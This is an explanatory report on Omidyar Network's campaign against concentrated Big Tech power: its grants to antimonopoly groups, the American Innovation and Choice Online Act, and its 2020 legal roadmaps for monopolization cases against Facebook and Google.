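# Omidyar Network's antitrust funding and its case against concentrated power in Big Tech and AI

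## Who Omidyar Network is and why it opposes concentrated power in technology

Omidyar Network is an American philanthropic organisation founded in 2004 and funded by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Omidyar Network's *Who We Are* reports commitments of more than $1.94 billion so far and lists "curbing the outsized power and influence of big tech" among the policy priorities the organisation published in 2025. For more than a decade after its founding, the network mostly backed ventures that used markets and technology to reach poor or excluded people. Since 2017 it has also criticised the largest technology companies, especially Google and Facebook, and it has come to argue that they hold unchecked power. It pays researchers, lawyers and campaigners who want to reduce that power.

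### A foundation joined to a company

Omidyar had run an ordinary private foundation since 1998 and had grown impatient with it. He wanted to put money into businesses as well as charities, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Founder of eBay Announces New Approach to His Giving* (2004). Iqbal Paroo, who oversaw his grants, said the change was also made because federal law limits how much lobbying foundations and charities can do, and the new organisation wanted a unit for influencing public policy.

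Omidyar Network consists of a limited liability company (LLC) and a 501(c)(3) foundation, which is a charity under the US tax code and faces tight limits on lobbying. The LLC lets the network buy shares in startups and give money to 501(c)(4) social welfare groups, which may lobby freely. Some grants pay for a named project, while others are general operating support, which the recipient may spend on any of its work. The law does not require the network to publish its 501(c)(4) grants, but Mike Kubzansky, then its chief executive, announced in *Charting a Course For More Inclusive and Equitable Societies* in 2020 that it would list them.

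The Omidyars fund several sister organisations, and press reports often attribute gifts from any of them simply to "Omidyar". Democracy Fund works on elections, journalism and government in the United States. It began inside Omidyar Network in 2011 and became an independent foundation in July 2014 (Democracy Fund, *Financials*). Luminate was the network's team for governance and citizen engagement until 2018, when the Omidyars made it a separate foundation. It works mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, but has also joined the European debate over Facebook. Omidyar Network concentrates on the United States. In March 2026 it named Michele Jawando, a civil rights lawyer and former Google executive, to succeed Kubzansky (Action News Jax, *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy*, 2026).

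### Some antitrust terms

Antitrust law is the law against monopolies, anticompetitive mergers and other conduct that suppresses competition. In the United States, a company does not break it simply by being large. A company commits the offence of monopolization when it gains or keeps monopoly power by excluding rivals rather than by offering a better product. For example, a search engine's owner can legally win every user on quality, but a court may find that it broke the law if it pays phone makers to shut out other search engines.

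A court that finds an antitrust violation can forbid the conduct, and can also order a structural remedy, which changes what the company owns through a forced sale or a break-up. Interoperability lets a rival service connect to and exchange data with a dominant one, so a person could leave Facebook and still exchange messages with friends who stayed. Omidyar Network funds several antimonopoly groups, which are nonprofits that campaign or do research against concentrated corporate power.

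### The complaint of 2017

The network's early criticism of social media used little of this vocabulary and concerned lies, hatred and the business of selling attention. In April 2017 Omidyar promised $100 million for work against false news and hate speech, as Farber reported in *Ebay Founder Pierre Omidyar Pledges $100 Million to Fight ‘Fake News’* (2017). In a Washington Post op-ed that October, he acknowledged that social media brings people together but wrote that "the monetization and manipulation of information is swiftly tearing us apart", as quoted in MediaPost's *Are Social Giants Killing Democracy?*

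*Is Social Media a Threat to Democracy?* (Deb, Donohue and Glaisyer, 2017), a longer paper written for Omidyar Network and Democracy Fund, accompanied the op-ed. It summarized the platforms' business model as "capture attention, then monetize it through advertising," then discussed six issues.

They began with echo chambers. Facebook's feed is based on what users and their friends already like, so it tends to show them more of the same. They borrowed an example from the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman. In 2014, a white user with mostly white friends might have seen little about the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, because few of those friends were sharing the story and Facebook's algorithm could rate it unlikely to spread. Videos of people pouring ice water over themselves for charity spread much more widely.

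Their next concern was false information. Veles, a Macedonian town of 55,000 people, was home to at least 100 pro-Trump websites, many of them full of invented news, and Google's advertising system, AdSense, paid the owners for the traffic. Another concern was that platforms make popular content seem legitimate. Facebook and Twitter give more prominence to what people already share, whether or not anyone has verified it. Google's autocomplete similarly gave prominence to prejudice. In 2013, it suggested completing "Women shouldn't" with "have rights".

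The fourth issue was political capture. Populist leaders, governments and their hired trolls can flood an open network with automated accounts. Such accounts produced close to 18 percent of Twitter traffic about the 2016 US presidential election. The fifth issue was personal data. Deb and colleagues described how the Trump campaign measured responses to 40,000 to 50,000 variants of its advertisements every day and adjusted them. They added that the same advertising business had taken the income that once paid for reporting. The last issue was hate speech and the exclusion of minorities. A local group in Myanmar found that Facebook eventually removed only 10 percent of the posts the group had reported as hateful.

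None of these charges depends on market share. The paper does stress scale, noting that Facebook's services reached 86 percent of internet users aged 16 to 64 in 33 countries, but it cites the figure to show influence over public debate. Economic concentration appears in a footnote about the decline of newspapers, which notes that Google and Facebook took 75 percent of all new online advertising spending in 2015. The paper also criticizes Twitter throughout, though Twitter was far smaller than either company.

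The proposed remedies fit that diagnosis. Deb and colleagues suggested that the companies change their algorithms, handle complaints better, give researchers data on how information is shared and targeted, and be more open about "dark advertising", meaning political advertisements that reach Facebook users outside the traditional rules. They worried that governments acting without the industry and civil society might make matters worse. Omidyar's op-ed, quoted in Democracy Fund's *Is Social Media a Threat to Democracy?* (2017), likewise asked the companies to "help lead the development and enforcement of clear industry safeguards", and none of these proposals involved breaking them up.

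### "Unchecked Power"

In 2018 Kubzansky wrote, in *How is Omidyar Network Evolving to Meet Today's Challenges?*, that helping individuals was no longer enough and that the organisation had to address the underlying "rules of the game". Less than two years later, in February 2020, the network applied this view to the platforms in *Unchecked Power*, the fullest statement of its case against them.

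The paper starts from seven harms:

- polluted online discourse and the unfair targeting of vulnerable communities
- the use of information as a weapon, and the competing realities that result
- weakened journalism and opaque political speech
- surveillance, abuse of data and behavioural persuasion
- addiction and damage to mental health
- anticompetitive behaviour, which squeezes innovation
- the undermining of democratic processes and institutions

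Most of this list carries over from 2017, but two entries are new. One covers addiction and depression, which Deb and colleagues had expressly set aside, and the other covers anticompetitive behaviour, which they had not alleged. The explanation changed more. Omidyar Network conceded that advertising incentives, lax regulation and outdated privacy rules all play a part, but it identified the root of all seven harms as the leading platforms' "unchecked exercise of power".

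The reasoning is roughly that a platform gathers more data about consumers than anyone else can and benefits from network effects, meaning that each new user makes the service more useful to the others. Together these produce market dominance, which makes the platform indispensable to people and businesses. With no competitor, regulator or other counterweight to stop it, the company then writes its own rules, which protect its position.

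"Unchecked" is broader than "monopolistic". Competition is only one possible check on power, and a monopoly under firm public supervision would not be unchecked in the paper's sense. The broader term makes the argument easier to defend, but it leaves open how much antitrust law is supposed to contribute to checking power.

The network named four dynamics that had given the companies such power. Governments accepted the idea that regulation is clumsy and kills innovation, so enforcement grew lax. Too many American politicians and regulators did not understand digital markets well enough to identify harms in time, while their European counterparts were more willing to act but struggled to find the right remedies. The companies spent heavily on lobbying and public relations, bought up competitors and weakened their own workers' movements. Finally, business outmanoeuvred the public interest groups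 and academics who might have objected, partly by funding them.

A philanthropist can do most about the last of these problems. If company money has silenced critics, other money can support them, and by 2020 the network was already funding Open Markets Institute, Public Knowledge and a Yale antitrust project. The inference is fair but awkward, because critics would still depend on a rich patron.

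The network proposed a package of remedies, including strict privacy laws that limit what companies may collect and antitrust action that could include structural remedies and the reversal of past mergers. It also wanted interoperability, a right for users to take their data elsewhere, training for judges and regulators, and perhaps a dedicated agency to oversee the dominant platforms. It questioned the non-voting and dual-class shares that let companies raise money from public investors while avoiding shareholder control. It called for clearer standards on content and support for companies with less harmful business models.

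The paper's strongest argument is that these measures depend on one another. If a court broke up Facebook but Congress passed no privacy law, the successor companies would still rely on advertising, and competition for the same users would give each a stronger reason to collect data and hold attention. The network called this a possible "race to the bottom". If Congress instead passed a privacy law but did nothing about competition, the dominant firms would keep collecting data from their own users while newcomers would find it harder to obtain any, so the law could entrench the companies it was meant to restrain. A tax on targeted advertisements would also fail on its own, because the platforms would continue to collect behavioural data to train their AI systems.

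The network also wrote that many of the proposals then in circulation relied on inadequate data and "unrealistic interpretations of the law". Later in 2020 it published its own legal papers on the conduct of Facebook and Google.

### The whistleblower and a rival diagnosis

In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, told a US Senate panel that the company put profit and growth ahead of its users' safety. She had leaked internal documents to support the charge. Politico then reported that Omidyar's organisations were helping her. According to *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*, The Hill's summary of that report, Luminate was running her press and government relations in Europe, and Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that supplied her lawyers, had received $150,000 the year before. Newser's *Frances Haugen's Fight Has a Billionaire Backer* (2021) identifies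 Luminate as the donor. The donation therefore came before Haugen was a public figure, and not from Omidyar Network. In these reports, the network's own contribution was a blog post that thanked whistleblowers and repeated that a few tech giants hold "tremendous, unchecked power".

Luminate confirmed the general picture in *New evidence of Facebook harms must lead to greater oversight*, promising to "directly support" public debate about Haugen's evidence. But Luminate and Omidyar Network, which had the same founders and funding, disagreed about the root cause of Facebook's faults. Luminate blamed "the product design and business model" and wanted rules for design features and for how platforms make money. It mentioned excessive market power only as one of several subjects on which the public needed more information. This was close to the position of 2017.

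### Would more competition help?

The disagreement matters because a court in a monopolization case can only deal with harm to competition, so it cannot order Facebook to be less addictive. It is therefore worth asking what would happen to each of the seven harms if the platforms had real rivals.

More competition would cure anticompetitive behaviour more or less by definition, and the gains to startups and their customers could be large. Journalism would probably benefit somewhat, because publishers who sell advertising space through two dominant companies have little bargaining power, and more buyers and intermediaries should leave them a bigger share. But advertisers also left newspapers because targeted advertisements suited them better, and a break-up would not bring them back. Political advertising would stay opaque until someone required disclosure.

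Competition could reduce surveillance or increase it. If people could leave a service without losing their friends, a company might win them over by collecting less data, and this is the best argument for interoperability. Yet the companies' revenue comes from advertisers, who pay for data. The network's own phrase "race to the bottom" describes what follows if the law sets no minimum standard for privacy.

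More competition might well make addiction worse, because rivals in an advertising market compete for hours of attention, and a product that people can easily put down loses. Direct rules on the product look more promising. *What does Meta’s US settlement on child safety mean for Europe?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes US litigation that forced Meta, Facebook's parent company, to overhaul its safety settings for teenagers, a remedy that did not depend on a competitor.

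Some of the best evidence that competition wouldn't cure disinformation and harassment is in a footnote to the 2017 paper. It says that Facebook's closed communities protect users from trolls but breed echo chambers, while Twitter's open design filters out false news better but exposes users to bots and intimidation. A user who switches between them exchanges one harm for another. The Veles websites are further evidence. They were small publishers with no market power, in a crowded market with almost no barriers to entry, and they competed by making things up. Smaller platforms would at least limit the reach of any one company's mistakes, which matters in a country like Myanmar, where many people got their news from Facebook.

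The remaining argument is that dominant companies use their profits to block regulation of every kind, so a legislature that wants rules on privacy or child safety has to reduce their power first. This indirect argument would cover all seven harms if it held. *Unchecked Power* supports part of it by describing the companies' lobbying, but it offers no comparison with a fragmented industry, and fragmented industries also lobby through their trade associations. The argument also has difficulty explaining Europe, where governments had already passed a broad data protection law while the same few companies dominated their markets. The paper itself describes European governments as more willing to act than American ones.

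## Which groups it funds, how much they receive and what they do

Omidyar Network funds critics to counter the platforms' influence, notably three antimonopoly groups. Open Markets Institute is a think tank, American Economic Liberties Project promotes antimonopoly policy in government, and Tech Oversight Project runs advertising and press campaigns aimed at legislators. Most of the network's known grants to them are between $150,000 and $350,000, a small part of its total giving.

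### How the network chooses and pays

Omidyar Network accepts no unsolicited proposals and finds its grantees through research, events, existing partners and other funders. Its programme and policy staff make most of the funding decisions, guided by multi-year priorities that its executives approve. A committee that includes board members may also review some awards, depending on their size and type. The average award in 2023–2024 was $205,000.

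Omidyar Network consists of a foundation and a company. Its list of grants includes $200,000 for Demand Progress Action, a lobbying group, in February 2024. The company presumably paid this, because the grant does not appear in the foundation's 2024 tax return. That return, *Return of Private Foundation*, reports no cash transfers to tax-exempt organisations other than charities.

In 2024 Open Markets received $150,000 of general operating support and a $150,000 project grant for research and education about AI. General support suits an advocacy group better because nobody knows a year ahead which bill or merger will matter. The group can also use general support for lobbying, within the legal limits for charities, although US tax law forbids private foundations to earmark grants for that purpose.

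### The grants on record

Omidyar Network's largest known antimonopoly grant went to the Anti-Monopoly Fund, a $10 million pooled fund at the nonprofit Economic Security Project. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of both the nonprofit and Facebook who had called for Facebook's break-up, announced the fund in October 2019. Freund (2019) reported in *Anti-Monopoly Money* that Omidyar Network gave $1 million. The fund planned to spend its money over about 18 months on academics, activists and "storytellers", including documentary makers, and to cover farming and aviation as well as technology. Anamitra Deb, who led the network's work on responsible technology, told Freund that the fund would act as a "clearinghouse" for groups that would otherwise have to approach many foundations. Omidyar Network named the Ford, Hewlett, Knight and Nathan Cummings foundations and the Open Society Foundations among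 its partners in the fund.

In February 2020 Deb and Rossi, writing for Omidyar Network, announced support for nine organisations but gave no amounts. The organisations were Center for American Progress Action Fund, Color of Change, Consumer Federation of America, Consumer Reports, Free Press Action Fund, Open Markets Action Fund, the Open Technology Institute at New America, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge. The money was for research, campaigns and watchdog work, and for bringing historically marginalised people into the debate.

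The table below lists these awards alongside the known grants to the three main groups. The figures for earlier years come from tax filings, as reported in InfluenceWatch's *Open Markets Institute*, a profile on a conservative website, and Grantable's *American Economic Liberties Project*, an entry in a grants database.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Open Markets Institute | $200,000 | General operating support | InfluenceWatch |
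| October 2019 | Anti-Monopoly Fund | $1,000,000 | Pooled fund for research, advocacy and organising | Freund |
| February 2020 | Nine groups | Not published | Research, campaigns and watchdog work | Deb and Rossi |
| 2021 | Open Markets Institute | $150,000 | Education on the harms of tech monopolies | InfluenceWatch |
| 2021–2022 | American Economic Liberties Project | $245,500 in two grants | Not shown | Grantable |
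| March 2023 | Open Markets Institute | $200,000 | Not shown | Omidyar Network |
| May 2023 | American Economic Liberties Project | $250,000 | General operating support | Omidyar Network; purpose from Grantable |
| December 2023 | Tech Oversight Project | $150,000 | Not shown | Omidyar Network |
| 2024 | American Economic Liberties Project | $350,000 | General operating support | Omidyar Network |
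| 2024 | Open Markets Institute | $150,000 | General operating support | Omidyar Network |
| 2024 | Open Markets Institute | $150,000 | Research and education on AI | Omidyar Network |

The three 2023 grants total $600,000, an average of $200,000 each, which is ordinary by the network's standards. In March 2023 the network also approved $7.5 million, more than twelve times that total, for Reset, a project of its sister organisation Luminate.

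Antimonopoly work is prominent in what Omidyar Network publishes but takes up little of its grant budget. In 2024 the foundation paid out $38.1 million, of which Open Markets and Economic Liberties together received $650,000, or 1.7 percent. The share rises to 2.4 percent if it includes Public Knowledge and a Yale project on the digital economy, which also work on competition policy. The same year the foundation paid $3 million to one project, the Trust for Civic Infrastructure, and $1.1 million to support a coalition for workers in California.

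Much less is known about 2025. Omidyar Network's *Financial Statements* (2026) show that the foundation's new grants fell from $37.7 million in 2024 to $23.5 million in 2025, even though its investments earned $56.6 million that year. The accounts don't name the recipients. At the end of 2024 the foundation had approved $2.9 million for future payment, but none of it was for the three groups, so any money it gave them in 2025 needed new approval.

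The totals for earlier years are also incomplete. The company discloses its grants voluntarily, and the latest entry on the network's list is from March 2024. Some money also reaches groups through intermediaries. For example, the Economic Security Project, which houses the Anti-Monopoly Fund, gave Economic Liberties $150,000 between 2021 and 2023, and some of that may have come from Omidyar.

### Open Markets Institute

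Barry Lynn, a former journalist, runs Open Markets. He argues that the Reagan administration changed how officials interpreted antitrust law without changing the law itself. Officials set aside its political purpose of protecting democracy and individual liberty from private power, and asked only whether a merger or practice made the economy more efficient. Freund reports Lynn's view that this let corporate power grow more concentrated over several decades, and that the platforms then made the danger more urgent by gaining control over how people communicate.

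Lynn developed these ideas at New America, a Washington think tank that Google funded generously. In June 2017 he publicly praised the European Union's $2.7 billion antitrust fine against Google, and New America soon cut ties with his team. Lynn said that Google's Eric Schmidt had complained to Anne-Marie Slaughter, the think tank's head. Slaughter said the reason was Lynn's lack of collegiality, not his statement. Morris (2017) wrote that the dismissal followed apparent political pressure from Google and that the scandal benefited Lynn, who quickly launched Open Markets as an independent organisation. Omidyar Network's nine grantees of 2020 included both Open Markets' lobbying arm and New America's Open Technology Institute.

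Open Markets' best-known campaign was Freedom From Facebook, which it led with Demand Progress. The coalition wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to make Facebook spin off Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In a 2018 op-ed, Sarah Miller of Open Markets and David Segal of Demand Progress also called for Facebook to be barred from new acquisitions for at least five years. InfluenceWatch's earliest record of an Omidyar grant to Open Markets is from 2019, so the network appears to have started funding the group after it took this position.

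Open Markets does not depend on the network either. The grants in the table equal about 4 percent of Open Markets' revenue in 2019 and 5 percent in 2021. The Hewlett Foundation gave it $250,000 in 2019, according to Hewlett Foundation's *Open Markets*, and awarded another $300,000 in October 2024. Ford has recently committed more than either funder, approving $715,000 between October 2024 and May 2025, according to Ford Foundation's *General Support*.

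### American Economic Liberties Project

Miller left Open Markets to lead the American Economic Liberties Project, and Open Markets gave it $370,000 in 2020. According to Pinpoint Policy Institute's hostile profile, *American Economic Liberties Project* (2025), the group aims to turn "intellectual victories" into policy changes. The two groups divide the work only roughly, since both publish research and press officials to act.

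Its Rethink Trade campaign extends beyond antitrust cases, opposing digital trade rules that would limit how governments can regulate technology companies. For example, if a trade agreement protects a company's right to move data across borders or keep its source code secret, a legislature may find it harder to regulate either. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the CS Fund each gave $100,000 specifically for the campaign in 2024, while Omidyar Network's $350,000 that year was unrestricted.

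Grantable counts $9.0 million in foundation grants to Economic Liberties between 2020 and 2024. The Sandler Foundation gave $2.75 million, Hewlett $1.25 million and Omidyar Network $845,500, or about 9 percent. The database leaves out donors who do not have to file, so Omidyar Network's true share may be lower. Ford has since become a large supporter, approving $250,000 in general support in May 2025 and, by January 2026, another $625,000 under *Core support for an initiative focused on the intersection of labor, technology*.

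### Tech Oversight Project and the American Innovation and Choice Online Act

Tech Oversight Project is smaller, with three employees in 2024, and more combative. It began in January 2022, planning to use election campaign methods to get competition bills through Congress. PYMNTS reported that its founders saw it as an answer to NetChoice and the Connected Commerce Council, industry-funded groups that advertised against regulation. Its *About Us* page describes its work as research, "rapid response" and "aggressive media tactics".

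Its first big cause was the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill by the Republican senator Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. If an online marketplace studies an independent shop's private sales data, copies the shop's best product and ranks the copy first, the government would usually have to prove monopolization under existing law. The bill would instead prohibit certain conduct by any platform above a set size, subject to some defences.

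The version that Grassley and Klobuchar, in *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*, summarise would forbid such a platform to:

- unfairly favour its own products or services
- misuse business customers' private data to copy and compete with them
- unfairly limit competitors' access to important features of the platform
- stop business users from retrieving their data or moving it elsewhere
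- retaliate against users who raise legal concerns

The bill also restricts unfair enforcement of a platform's terms of service. Its rules on access and data would bring some interoperability without a break-up, so it closely matches the remedies in *Unchecked Power*.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an earlier version 16 to 6 in January 2022, two days after Tech Oversight Project launched. That June, the group bought television and digital ads supporting the bill and a companion bill on app stores. The ads ran in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Nevada, New Hampshire and Washington, DC. All five states had a Democratic senator seeking re-election that autumn. The bill never received a full Senate vote. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reports that versions of it died amid strong opposition from the technology industry.

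Grassley and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill on 10 June 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley now chairs (U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026)). The new text covers only platforms that have average annual revenue of at least $175 billion and reach at least 34 percent of US subscriber households or of monthly users over 12. The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), which supports the bill, told the sponsors that their significant revisions had generally improved it.

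Critics object to the basic design. Truth on the Market's *AICOA Rises from the Grave Still Looking for a Theory of Harm* (2026) argues that the new version makes liability easier to establish and defences harder, and treats a company's size as proof of harm. The criticism has some merit, since a large platform that puts its own map beside its search results may be helping its users. But supporters can reply that monopolization cases take so long that a rival may close before it wins, and that a rule with known limits at least lets companies know in advance what they may not do.

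Omidyar Network was one of Tech Oversight Project's two main funders when it launched. The Washington Post described the project at the time as "primarily funded by the Omidyar Network", in an article that beSpacific reposted as *Big Tech foes launch ‘campaign-style’ initiative to push for antitrust legislation*. A report in The Hill, which the group quotes on its website, names the Economic Security Project as the other main backer. Neither account gives an amount.

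The description may no longer hold. The group's revenue was $1.1 million in 2022, $782,299 in 2023 and $910,105 in 2024, according to Grantable's *The Tech Oversight Project*. The network's $150,000 grant of December 2023 would be 19 percent of 2023 revenue or 16 percent of 2024 revenue, depending on when it arrived. The public copy of the 2024 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, omits the donors' names. On its website, the group credits "everyday people who want to hold Big Tech accountable" and names no foundation. The omission is legal but awkward for an organisation that attacks industry front groups.

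### From grantees into government

Several people from these groups later enforced antitrust law under President Biden. Lina Khan, once Open Markets' legal director, joined the FTC in June 2021 and became its chair. Miller left Economic Liberties for the FTC in 2023. InfluenceWatch lists her as special adviser to Khan, while Pinpoint lists her as Khan's chief of staff. Sally Hubbard, another former Open Markets employee, became special counsel in the Justice Department's antitrust division.

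The dates only partly support critics' claim that these careers show Omidyar bought influence over the agencies. When the network explained its 2019 grant to Open Markets, it wrote of building on the legacy of Khan, whom it called the group's "former" director of legal policy, so the grant funded an institution she had left. Her appointment two years later owed more to her own writing and to a president who wanted stricter enforcement than to the grant. The link is closer for Miller, because the network was funding Economic Liberties while she ran it, but a grant to someone's employer is still weak evidence of control over what she later does in office.

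People also move between Omidyar Network and its grantees. Nidhi Hegde, executive director of Economic Liberties, previously worked for both Open Markets and the network, according to Pinpoint. This movement helps the network find people it trusts, but because it takes no applications, groups outside that circle have a harder time getting noticed.

### A billionaire against concentrated power

Pinpoint accuses Economic Liberties of hypocrisy for relying on rich foundations, "the very kind of concentrated financial influence it claims to oppose". The complaint applies at least as well to Omidyar Network. One couple's fortune from a technology company supports it, and voters cannot remove its directors. Freund noted in 2019 that Pierre Omidyar still sat on eBay's board and was among its largest shareholders. eBay competes with Amazon, one of the companies the antimonopoly groups most want to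 restrain, and its revenue is far below the threshold in the 2026 bill. This interest is worth knowing about, although nothing in the grants suggests that it guided them, and the network's own papers concentrate on Facebook and Google.

The network replies that its grantees have "complete control over how to manage their programs and operations" and are independent in their priorities and public statements. This answers the charge that the network dictates what they do, but a funder that invites every grantee can choose people who already agree with it and never need instructions. Formally independent grantees may also still fear losing their next grant, which was the suspicion about Google's money at New America.

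Having many donors reduces that danger. Economic Liberties could survive losing Omidyar's 9 percent, and Open Markets could survive the loss of Omidyar's money even more easily. But Sandler, Hewlett and Omidyar together supplied just over half of the foundation money that Grantable counts for Economic Liberties, and Hewlett, Ford and Omidyar all joined the Anti-Monopoly Fund. If a few such foundations lost interest at the same time, the groups would be in financial trouble.

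It is harder to say who else should pay for antitrust advocacy. Competition benefits millions of people slightly, and few of them will donate to an antitrust think tank. The big tech companies, meanwhile, have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on lobbying, advertising and research, and a rule against billionaire funding would mostly leave them unopposed. Asking for disclosure is more practical. Omidyar Network already publishes more than the law requires, and it could require recipients of its 501(c)(4) grants to name their main funders.

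## The legal papers against Facebook and Google and what the courts decided

Omidyar Network also published three legal papers of its own in 2020, which it called roadmaps, on how the American government might sue Google and Facebook for monopolization. The first covered Google's digital advertising business (18 May), the second Facebook (9 June) and the third Google search (25 June). The government has since sued over all three businesses. It won both cases against Google and lost the one against Facebook's parent company, Meta. No court has broken up either company.

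Fiona Scott Morton and David Dinielli wrote all three papers. Scott Morton, a Yale economist, was chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division in 2011–12. Dinielli, then a senior adviser to the network, had helped lead the department's successful challenge to AT&T's merger with T-Mobile. Public Knowledge, a network grantee, contributed to the Facebook paper.

Most of the evidence in *Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Scott Morton and Dinielli, 2020) came from Britain. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, had collected data from Facebook and other companies and published an interim report in 2019. Scott Morton and Dinielli described what an American lawsuit would look like if the facts in the United States were similar. They did not investigate Facebook themselves and had not seen the evidence American agencies were collecting.

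### Facebook's market and its share

A monopolization case usually starts by defining a market. The standard test is to imagine one company controlling a group of products and ask whether it could raise the price a little without losing too many customers. If too many would switch to other products, the group is too narrow. Facebook charges its users nothing, so Scott Morton and Dinielli suggested imagining a small drop in quality instead of a price increase.

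Scott Morton and Dinielli then separated social networks from the rest of social media and left YouTube out of the market. People go to YouTube mainly for entertainment and how-to videos, often made by strangers, but they go to Facebook for news of friends and family. Facebook also has a "social graph", a map of who knows whom, which YouTube lacks. If Facebook got worse, a user who wanted photos of a cousin's baby would not find them on YouTube.

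Facebook's share depends heavily on whether YouTube is included. From 2015 to 2019, Facebook's main site accounted for 59 to 80 percent of the time Britons spent on social networks excluding YouTube, and 32 to 58 percent when YouTube was included.

Scott Morton and Dinielli also argued that TikTok was no substitute for Facebook, because 70 percent of TikTok's users visited Facebook too. That doesn't follow, because the two apps may be competing for the time of people who use both.

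The CMA's figures for 2018 and 2019 supplied the main evidence of monopoly power:

- Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp together had 75 percent of the time spent on social networks. Snapchat came next with 13 percent.
- Facebook's main site reached 83 percent of British internet users.
- The company earned a return of about 50 percent on its capital, against a cost of capital of about 9 percent.
- It took almost half of all revenue from display advertising, more than four times as much as YouTube.

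Scott Morton and Dinielli overstated their case when they wrote in their introduction that no rival in a decade had captured more than 5 percent of the social network market. Their own figure for Snapchat is 13 percent. The 5 percent figure comes from the CMA's wider definition of the market, which included YouTube.

Profits like Facebook's would normally attract competitors, and the paper attributes the lack of competitors mainly to network effects. A Verizon customer can call an AT&T customer, so nobody needs to choose the same phone company as their friends. Social networks don't connect this way, so once one has a clear lead, new users join it and the market "tips".

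### Buying rivals, cutting them off and misleading users

Scott Morton and Dinielli also had to show exclusion, and they began with Facebook's acquisitions. Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, days after investors had valued it at $500 million. Two years later it paid $19 billion for WhatsApp, which had almost no revenue and which Google had offered to buy for $10 billion. Scott Morton and Dinielli took these premiums as a sign that Facebook was paying to remove competitors. Google's offer complicates that inference, because Google had no dominant social network to protect and was still willing to pay a great deal for WhatsApp.

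Onavo, an app Facebook bought in 2013, is stronger evidence. It was marketed as a way to protect users' privacy by sending their traffic through a secure channel, but Facebook used the data to see which other apps people opened and how often. According to the paper, Facebook then bought or cut off several of the fastest-growing ones. Scott Morton and Dinielli argued that this pattern could be the "cornerstone" of a case, though they did not claim that any single purchase broke the law.

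Facebook also controlled its application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which outside apps exchange data with it. When Twitter launched Vine, an app for six-second videos, in 2013, a Facebook executive proposed shutting off Vine's access to users' friend lists that same day. Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." A House of Commons committee later published the emails. Facebook let people post material from other networks onto Facebook, but not from Facebook onto other networks.

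The most unusual charge was that Facebook harmed competition by deceiving people about privacy. Scott Morton and Dinielli, drawing on work by Dina Srinivasan, wrote that Facebook attracted early users by promising not to harvest their data. From 2010, its "Like" buttons on other websites sent it information about readers, while it assured the public that it would not use the buttons for tracking. The deception meant that networks that did protect their users looked no better than Facebook, and some may have left the market early as a result. Facebook later required people to let it profit from their data in order to use the site.

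### How a free service can harm its users

The paper measures harm by a "quality-adjusted price". If a café charges the same for a smaller coffee, its customers are paying more for what they get. Likewise, Facebook's quality-adjusted price rises when it takes more data or offers a worse service, even though users still pay nothing. In one survey cited by the CMA, only 15 percent of people were happy for companies to use their data to show them more relevant advertisements. Advertisers pay higher prices and cannot fully check whether anyone saw their advertisements, and publishers lose income when Facebook uses data about their readers to sell its own advertising space.

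Scott Morton and Dinielli also counted addictive content, false political advertisements and groups for conspiracy theorists as signs of low quality. This brought several of Omidyar Network's 2017 complaints into antitrust law, but the argument would be hard to prove in court. Some users seek out content that others consider a defect, and a judge has no obvious way to weigh one group's loss against the other's enjoyment.

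The paper mostly leaves remedies aside, but it says that reversing an acquisition could be an important part of a remedy and that a court might also have to order interoperability. Without interoperability, an independent Instagram would face the same network effects as any other competitor.

### The reply from Facebook's side

In *An Anticlimactic Ending in the “Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook”*, Chris Renner (2020) attacked the argument about acquisitions. Renner was a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that represented Facebook. He disclosed that the column would contribute to a longer paper he was preparing with Facebook's support.

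Renner argued that nobody could show what Instagram and WhatsApp would have become on their own. Both grew under Facebook, and the CMA's final report found signs that Facebook's resources had helped Instagram succeed. The FTC had also examined both deals at the time and taken no action, and the European Commission had called Facebook and WhatsApp "if anything, distant competitors".

Scott Morton and Dinielli had partly anticipated this. They argued that a challenger benefits consumers even if it fails, because the leading company has to improve while the threat lasts. One of their examples was eBay, Pierre Omidyar's company, which began to guarantee purchases after Amazon opened a rival auction site with a guarantee. Renner replied that the benefit depends on the two products being close substitutes. Anyone who assumes that Instagram would have become a direct rival should also assume that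 Snapchat or Pinterest might, which makes Facebook's power look less durable.

*An Analysis of the “Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook”*, a broader critique from Competition Policy International, argues that the facts about market power and barriers to entry are "equally consistent with vibrant and dynamic innovation-based competition". Its published abstract lists no author or funder. The critique may be the longer paper Renner had promised, in which case Facebook supported it.

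The objection works well against the evidence on profits and market share, because a company that invents something popular will have high profits and a large market share. It works less well against the evidence from Onavo and the Vine emails, which shows Facebook watching for threats and disabling one. But American courts seldom require a company to help its competitors, so the emails hurt Facebook's reputation more than they helped the legal case against it.

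### Google's place in every stage of an advertising sale

Scott Morton and Dinielli (2020), in *Roadmap for a Digital Advertising Monopolization Case Against Google*, applied the same method to Google's advertising business. While a news site loads, a publisher ad server offers the empty ad space for sale, an exchange auctions it, and a demand-side platform bids on behalf of advertisers. Omidyar Network's *Antitrust Experts Raise New Concerns about Google’s Digital Advertising Dominance* (2020) gives the CMA's estimates of Google's share at each stage: 90 percent of ad servers, 40 to 60 percent of exchanges and 50 to 70 percent of demand-side platforms.

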